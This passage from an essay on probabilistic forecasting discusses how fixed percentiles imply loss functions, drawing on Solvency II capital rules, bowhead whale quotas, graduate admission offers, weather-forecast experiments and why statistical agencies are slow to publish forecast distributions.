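The Trustees leave it to Congress to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the European Union, the law sets the acceptable risk for private insurers. Solvency II, in force since 2016, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with a probability of 99.5 per cent. Insurers must also hold extra capital specifically for longevity risk, according to *A unified approach to mortality modelling using state-space framework*.

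An insurer can use its own model of the losses, if the supervisor approves it, or a standard formula. For longevity, the formula assumes a sudden and permanent fall of 20 per cent in death rates at all ages. In the annuity example, applying this fall to the median survival raises the price from 15.64 to about 16.25, or by 3.9 per cent. The insurer would need about €6,100 of capital for a pension of €10,000 a year, before any allowance for risks that offset each other.

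A price of 16.25 is at about the 98th percentile of the distribution that Fung and colleagues calculated. This does not show that the standard formula is too lenient, because their distribution covers thirty years and the formula covers one. An insurer learns only a little about future death rates in a single year, and it can raise new capital after a bad one. But in a crisis many insurers may need new capital at once, and members who have already bought their annuities cannot pay more. The thirty-year distribution is the relevant one for those members, and by that measure their protection is below 99.5 per cent.

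### What a fixed percentile implies about costs

When costs are proportional to the size of the surplus or shortfall, a percentile rule implies how harmful a shortfall is relative to the cost of spare capital. Suppose that holding a spare euro of capital for a year costs 6 cents. Under a 99.5 per cent rule, the insurer needs the last euro with a probability of 0.005, so holding it is worthwhile only if a missing euro does at least 0.06 / 0.005 = €12 of harm. Under a 95 per cent rule, the figure would be €1.20. The legislators who chose 99.5 per cent therefore acted as if a missing euro were ten times as harmful as a 95 per cent rule would imply.

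A figure of twelve euros of harm per missing euro may be defensible, since an insurer's failure can leave pensioners without income and alarm other insurers' customers. But the same 99.5th percentile applies to car insurers and pension insurers. A pensioner of 85 cannot earn back the money lost to an unpaid claim, as a car owner usually can. A legislator who based the percentiles on costs would probably set different ones for the two kinds of insurer.

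Other loss functions lead to other rules. If the main harm is the failure itself, whatever the size of the shortage, an insurer should add capital until the cost of holding one more euro equals the resulting fall in the probability of failure times the cost of a failure. If losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of €10 million, the 99.5th percentile is the right choice when a failure costs €41 million. With a standard deviation of €100 million, it is the right choice when a failure costs €415 million. The same percentile therefore suits both insurers only if the cost of a failure grows in proportion to the standard deviation of losses.

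The European Union's rule has a more serious defect if large shortages are more than proportionally harmful, because it ignores the size of losses beyond the 99.5th percentile. An insurer that would be €10 million short in the worst 0.5 per cent of years needs the same capital as one that would be €1 billion short. Switzerland's solvency test addresses this by using the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases. For normally distributed losses, the two tests require almost the same capital, 2.67 standard deviations in Switzerland and 2.58 in the European Union, but they differ more when the tail is heavy.

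There are still good reasons for a fixed percentile. Supervisors can apply it to every insurer without first agreeing on the price of a lost pension. They also cannot leave the choice to insurers, whose owners lose at most what they invested and have little reason to pay for capital that protects only customers. A fixed percentile implies a loss function, which is adequate as long as the harm per missing euro is roughly constant. But a legislator who had to defend the €12 openly would have to explain what it includes.

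The calculation also requires a reliable 99.5th percentile, which nobody can check directly. If an insurer's true level of protection were 98 per cent instead of 99.5, losses would exceed its capital four times as often, but there would still be a two-in-three chance of no such loss in twenty independent years. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed shape of the tail. In the life expectancy model, the ceiling of 1.15 years on the long-run gain largely determines that shape.

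## Whaling quotas and student admissions

Legislators chose the 99.5th percentile for European insurers without having to say how bad a shortage would be. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes two other decisions that people based on a predictive distribution without specifying a loss function. An international commission limited the number of bowhead whales that Inuit hunters could catch, and a university department chose how many graduate students to offer funding. Both decisions turned out well, which raises some doubt about how much an explicit loss function adds.

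### A safe catch of bowhead whales

The Inuit of Alaska and Siberia have hunted bowhead whales in small numbers for centuries, for food and as part of their culture. Yankee and European whalers severely depleted the stock in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and their hunt effectively ended around 1915. The International Whaling Commission, founded in 1946, later had to decide how many whales the Inuit could take. It wanted the stock to recover, but a ban would have punished the Inuit for damage others had done.

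The quota depends on the replacement yield, the greatest number of whales that hunters can take in a year without the population shrinking. Nobody can observe this number directly, so the Commission's Scientific Committee calculated it with a cohort-component model in which kills took the place of migration. The model uses birth and death rates at each age, which are uncertain. Until 1991, scientists ran it with central, high and low values of these rates and treated the range of results as a rough prediction interval. The Committee then rejected this practice because the range had no probabilistic interpretation and a quota based on it could be riskier than it seemed.

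Suppose a stock of 8,000 whales has a birth rate of 5 per cent a year and a natural death rate of 3 per cent, so that the replacement yield is 160 whales a year. Each rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the scientists set the low and high values for each rate half a point from the central estimate, the lowest yield in their table is 80. If they set them a quarter of a point away, the lowest yield is 120. Either yield looks like a worst case, but the chance that the true yield is lower is 8 per cent for the first and 24 per cent for the second.

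Raftery and two colleagues replaced the variants with a method they called Bayesian melding. A computer draws the uncertain inputs from prior distributions, runs the model, and gives the run more weight if its results agree with independent evidence, such as counts of whales. Thousands of weighted runs give a predictive distribution of the replacement yield. If surveys showed that the invented stock would grow by 2.5 per cent a year without hunting, with a standard error of half a percentage point, the central estimate of the yield would rise from 160 to 187 and its standard deviation would fall from 57 to 33.

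The Committee recommended the 5th percentile of the distribution as an upper limit for the quota. In the example, the surveys raised that limit from 67 whales to 133. Even if they had confirmed the old central estimate of 160, the limit would have risen to 106. A low percentile moves up when the distribution narrows, so hunters benefit from better research under this rule.

The Commission, made up mostly of politicians and senior officials from 40 countries, accepted the recommendation and set the quota slightly below the limit. Over the next ten years the stock grew substantially and the hunt continued. The rule should produce this result, but the result is weak evidence that the distribution for the yield was right, because the stock would also have grown if the scientists had badly underestimated the yield. In that case, the Inuit would have given up whales they could safely have caught.

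The whale model also led indirectly to the United Nations' fertility projections. In the interview *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections* (Alexander and Raftery, 2024), Raftery recalls that the demographers Tuljapurkar and Lee had commented on the parallels with human populations. When a United Nations official asked around in 2004 for help with uncertainty, Tuljapurkar recommended Raftery, in essence because he had done it for whales.

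### Agreeing on a percentile

The Scientific Committee considered formal decision theory for such problems but generally did not use it, because it thought members could not agree on how to weigh the harm that killing a whale does to the stock against the benefit to an Inuit community. Members did agree to keep the risk of a shrinking stock at 5 per cent or less.

If losses are proportional to the distance between the quota and the replacement yield, at a different rate on each side, the best quota is the quantile at the critical ratio. Since 0.05 is 1 / (1 + 19), setting the quota at the 5th percentile still implies that a whale taken above the yield is 19 times as bad as a whale that the hunters could safely have taken but did not.

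Delegates can agree on a percentile even if they disagree about how much worse it is to allow one whale too many than one too few. Suppose one delegation thinks it is 9 times as bad and another thinks it is 49 times as bad. Their best quotas are the 10th and 2nd percentiles, which in the example are 145 and 120 whales after the surveys. The 5th percentile, at 133, is about halfway between them. Before the surveys, their quotas would have been 44 whales apart instead of 25, so better data also make the disagreement easier to settle.

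Each delegation can support 5 per cent for its own reasons, and nobody has to publicly defend a value for a whale. But delegations then have no reason to revisit the figure when circumstances change. As the stock recovers, catching one whale too many does less harm, so the ratio should probably fall. Like the insurers' percentile, the 5 per cent rule ignores the size of an excess. An excess of a few whales in one year does little damage if the Commission lowers the quota after the next count, but the same excess repeated for decades could undo the recovery.

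Raftery thinks the single number helped. Once the Committee agreed on the 5th percentile, the delegates focused on it and largely ignored the rest of the distribution. They had no more to absorb than they would from a traditional forecast, and the scientists still took responsibility for the figure.

### Twenty-three offers

The Department of Statistics at the University of Washington, where Raftery teaches, makes funded offers to graduate students in December for the following September and cannot withdraw them. The funding comes from teaching assistantships and from research assistantships, which depend on grants that professors may not yet have won. If too few students accept, teaching assistantships go to students from other departments, who know less statistics. If too many accept, the department has to find money elsewhere in the university, which is difficult but possible.

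Until 2009 the department based the number of offers on expected numbers of graduates and grants and an assumed acceptance rate. Over the last five years of this practice it lost about four teaching posts a year, compared with a typical incoming class of ten. In 2010 the faculty decided to use a probabilistic forecast, and Raftery built it around an accounting equation:

Y = T + R₁ + R₂ + G + L − C − A

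Y is the number of teaching posts lost. T is the number of teaching posts available, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of research posts inside and outside the department. C is the number of current students, of whom G will graduate and L will drop out by September, and A is the number of new students who accept. The printed equation has another term, D, which Raftery does not define. With 25 teaching posts, 15 and 5 research posts, 45 current students, 8 graduating, 2 dropping out and 10 acceptances, Y is zero. With 12 acceptances, Y is −2, so two students have no funding from the usual sources.

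T and C are known in December, and each of the other quantities has its own distribution. Raftery asked every professor for the probability of having each possible number of research posts and combined the answers. If one professor has an even chance of one post or none, and another has an 80 per cent chance of one post, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The distributions of outside research posts and dropouts come from past records, and the distribution of graduations comes from the progress of current students. Acceptances follow a binomial distribution, which assumes that each student with an offer accepts independently and with the same probability. A computer draws a value for each quantity many times and calculates Y each time.

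The table below gives the results for five possible numbers of offers. Each number of offers would be best at a particular ratio of the cost of losing a teaching post to the cost of funding one more student. The last column gives that ratio, calculated from the percentiles.

| Offers | 10th percentile of posts lost | 33rd | 50th | 67th | 90th | Raftery's description | Implied cost of a lost post |
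|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Very conservative | One ninth |
| 17 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Conservative | Half |
| 20 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Break-even | Equal |
| 23 | −6 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 3 | Bold | 2 times |
| 30 | −9 | −6 | −5 | −3 | 0 | Very bold | 9 times |

The head of the department chose 23. At that number the chance of losing a post is about one in three. As with one more school place, the expected costs on the two sides balance if

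1/3 × cost of a lost post = 2/3 × cost of finding money for a student

which makes a lost post twice as bad. Raftery points this out only in hindsight, since nobody in a department of trained statisticians had stated a loss function or asked for one. The department funded everyone who accepted quite comfortably, and it was still using the method four years later.

Any number of offers would have implied some ratio, so the implied ratio explains the choice but does not show whether it was right. Comparing the ratios from several years is more informative. If the choices implied a ratio of 2 one year and 0.5 the next, and nothing in the department had changed, one of the two decisions was probably a mistake.

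Most of the improvement probably came from a better central estimate. The percentiles for 23 offers imply that Y has a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the old method had been right on average, its five-year average would have been within about 3 posts of zero 95% of the time, so an average loss of four posts a year suggests that it was biased. If Y is normally distributed and a lost post really is twice as bad as finding money for a student, the expected annual cost, counting one student's funding as one unit, is 8.7 for a method that loses four posts on average, 4.2 for one that breaks even on average, and 3.8 for the bold choice. Removing the bias saves 4.5 units, and allowing for the unequal costs saves another 0.4.

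Some of the forecast's simplifications make it too narrow. It treats the professors' research posts as independent, although a year with little grant money would affect many of them at once. It also uses one estimated acceptance rate, and an error in that rate applies to every offer. If the rate were uncertain by 8 percentage points, the distribution for 23 offers would be about an eighth wider. The model also leaves out the second round of offers that the department sometimes makes. A department that can add offers later has less reason to risk making too many in the first round.

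### Five kinds of user

Raftery draws on these two cases and three others, which concern weather forecasts, the HIV epidemic and the United Nations' population projections, to distinguish five kinds of user:

| User | What the user needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low Stakes User | One best figure, since errors cost little or about the same in both directions | Someone choosing between a sweater and a short-sleeved shirt |
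| General Assessor | An idea of how accurate the forecast is likely to be | Readers of the annual report by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV |
| Change Assessor | A way to tell whether a change is larger than expected | A health official who sees the share of people with HIV rise |
| Risk Avoider | The figure that keeps the risk of a bad outcome acceptably low | The whaling commission |
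| Decision Theorist | The whole distribution, to combine with a stated loss function | A wind power company that pays penalties for supplying too little energy |

None of the five cases involved a Decision Theorist. Raftery concludes that formal decision theory has limited uses, mainly where all losses are monetary, and that people often do not know their own loss functions.

The last two kinds of user are more alike than they look in the table, because a Risk Avoider's percentile is also the best choice under some ratio of costs. For example, Raftery suggests planning school closures on a high percentile of future enrolment, such as the 90th. Even if the central projection has enrolment falling, there can be a substantial chance that it stays level or rises, and a town that closes a school may have to reopen it or find other premises. For the town with an expected 1,000 pupils and a standard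 deviation of 80, the 90th percentile means keeping 1,103 places, which is the best number if closing one place too many is nine times as bad as keeping one too many.

In the schools example, keeping an empty place costs £2,000 and the best number of places was 1,124. If upkeep cost £10,000 instead, the best number would be 1,055. The 90th percentile is a sensible default until a town has worked out its costs, after which it should use the percentile those costs imply.

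### Experiments with weather forecasts

Advice to use percentiles and probabilities helps little if people misunderstand them. Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, tested people's understanding with weather forecasts, as part of a project with Raftery and others. The abstract of *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* describes the task.

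Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided in each of 120 trials whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Only some of them received probabilities. The researchers worried that people would hesitate to act at low probabilities, even where the cost-loss threshold is low.

Raftery describes a 2012 study by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people given probabilities made better decisions than people without them, though not the best possible ones. Participants who received advice based on the optimal rule followed it only if they also saw the probabilities. This is a reason to publish the distribution next to a recommended percentile, even if most users look only at the percentile.

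In one experiment, people deciding whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when they were given the probability of winds above 20 knots. They made far more when they were given the probability of winds below 20 knots, although either probability can be worked out from the other. The choice between percentages and phrases like "1 time in 10" made much less difference, and in another study people understood percentages better. A planner deciding whether to add classrooms should therefore see the probability of a shortage rather than the probability that the existing places will be enough.

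Joslyn and Savelli also found that people who see only a single figure already have their own, largely unjustified ideas about its error. Leaving out the uncertainty therefore does not stop users from adjusting a forecast.

The experiments are good evidence that people without statistical training can use probabilities. Grounds notes in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, a dissertation supervised by Joslyn, that it was unclear whether everyone benefits equally. Demographic decisions also differ from the laboratory task, in which a participant who salts roads 120 times can learn from the results. A town that builds a school may wait twenty years to find out whether the forecast was good.

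### The case for stating the costs

Raftery was also one of sixteen signatories of *Probabilistic population forecasts for informed decision making* (Bijak, Alberts and colleagues, 2015), a letter that argues for more use of distributions in decisions. It calls a proper description of uncertainty a key basis for informed decisions and recommends changes for official statisticians to make. Eleven of the signatories had been listed as speakers at the Centre for Population Change's *Workshop on use of probabilistic forecasts* (2014), where demographers and people from a weather service, a central bank and aviation discussed the obstacles to using such forecasts.

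Two of the signatories, Bijak and Bryant, argued for loss functions more fully a year later in *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* (2016). They describe a posterior distribution combined with a loss function as "an elegant statistical system for decision-making". They add that it requires users to state their losses at least approximately, and that demographers have hardly explored this approach.

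The main reply to the objection that people cannot state their losses is that they rarely need to state them in full. Raftery concedes that decision theory may apply more widely than the five cases suggest, because under the quantile rule, which Gneiting studied in general form in 2011, a user only has to say roughly how much worse it is to predict too much than too little. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) requires even less detail, allowing an informal loss function, and recommends tilting policy away from the worse outcome when uncertainty is large.

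A forecaster can also infer a user's cost ratio from their choices, as in the last column of the admissions table. Alexander and Raftery describe a similar approach to life expectancy, in which United Nations staff adjusted some countries' projected curves by hand and statisticians turned the range of adjustments into prior distributions. The staff had good intuitions about results but not about statistical parameters. Users may likewise find it easier to choose a row of a table than to name a cost ratio.

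A department that bears both kinds of loss can settle on a ratio of 2, but hunters and conservationists bear different losses, and calculation cannot determine whose losses should count for more. A table of quotas with the ratio each implies would at least show them how many whales they disagree over.

### Why statistical offices have been slow

Bijak and King, who co-wrote the letter, responded in the medical journal The BMJ that the probability of getting any single projection exactly right is essentially zero. They saw communication with users as the main challenge. Researchers at the US Census Bureau had met the same difficulty a decade earlier. *Developing Official Stochastic Population Forecasts at the US Census Bureau* (2004) describes users "accustomed to simple, deterministic answers", and an obligation to publish so much detail by race, Hispanic origin, age and sex that a probabilistic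 forecast becomes much harder to produce.

Another reason, according to Bijak and Bryant, is that statistical agencies fear being called subjective and so have avoided Bayesian methods, which require a prior. They answer that every serious analysis involves choices the data cannot settle, and that a written prior makes those choices visible. This is a convincing defence of priors, since high and low projection variants also depend on judgement. But a loss function expresses what a government values, and an agency has good reason to leave that to its users.

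Wilson and Shalley (2019), in *Subnational population forecasts*, suggest further reasons, including the cost of the methods, a fear that wide intervals make forecasters look incompetent, and a belief that users are not interested. But in their survey of Australian forecast users, 60 of the 67 people who answered the question wanted information about uncertainty, though the survey probably attracted people with an interest in the subject. One respondent who did not want it feared that each government department would pick the number that suited it best. It would be right for departments with different costs to pick different numbers, but nobody can check those costs unless the departments state them.

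Raftery suggests that some decision-makers prefer a single number because they can blame the forecaster if it is wrong. Keyfitz had accused the agencies of publishing variants to shift responsibility to users. Publishing a distribution with a stated cost ratio would divide responsibility clearly between forecasters and users, which may be partly why neither side has been eager for it.

Practical obstacles also limit the use of probabilistic forecasts. The European project that forecast Norway's population had little effect on European statistical agencies, according to Alexander and Raftery, while the United Nations adopted a probabilistic method after years of joint work and with software that its own staff could run. Wilson, in *How confident can we be about forecasts of Australia's older population?*, considers probabilistic forecasts too complex and too demanding of data for many producers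 and instead proposes a "shelf life", the number of years ahead for which at least 80 per cent of past forecast errors stayed within 5 per cent. For Australians aged 65 and over it is at least 20 years, but for their share of the population it is only 8, because the total population is harder to forecast. The shelf life is easy to understand, but it treats a 5 per cent error as equally tolerable whether the forecast is too high or too low. A school planner can use it to judge how far ahead to rely on a forecast, but not to decide how many spare places to build.
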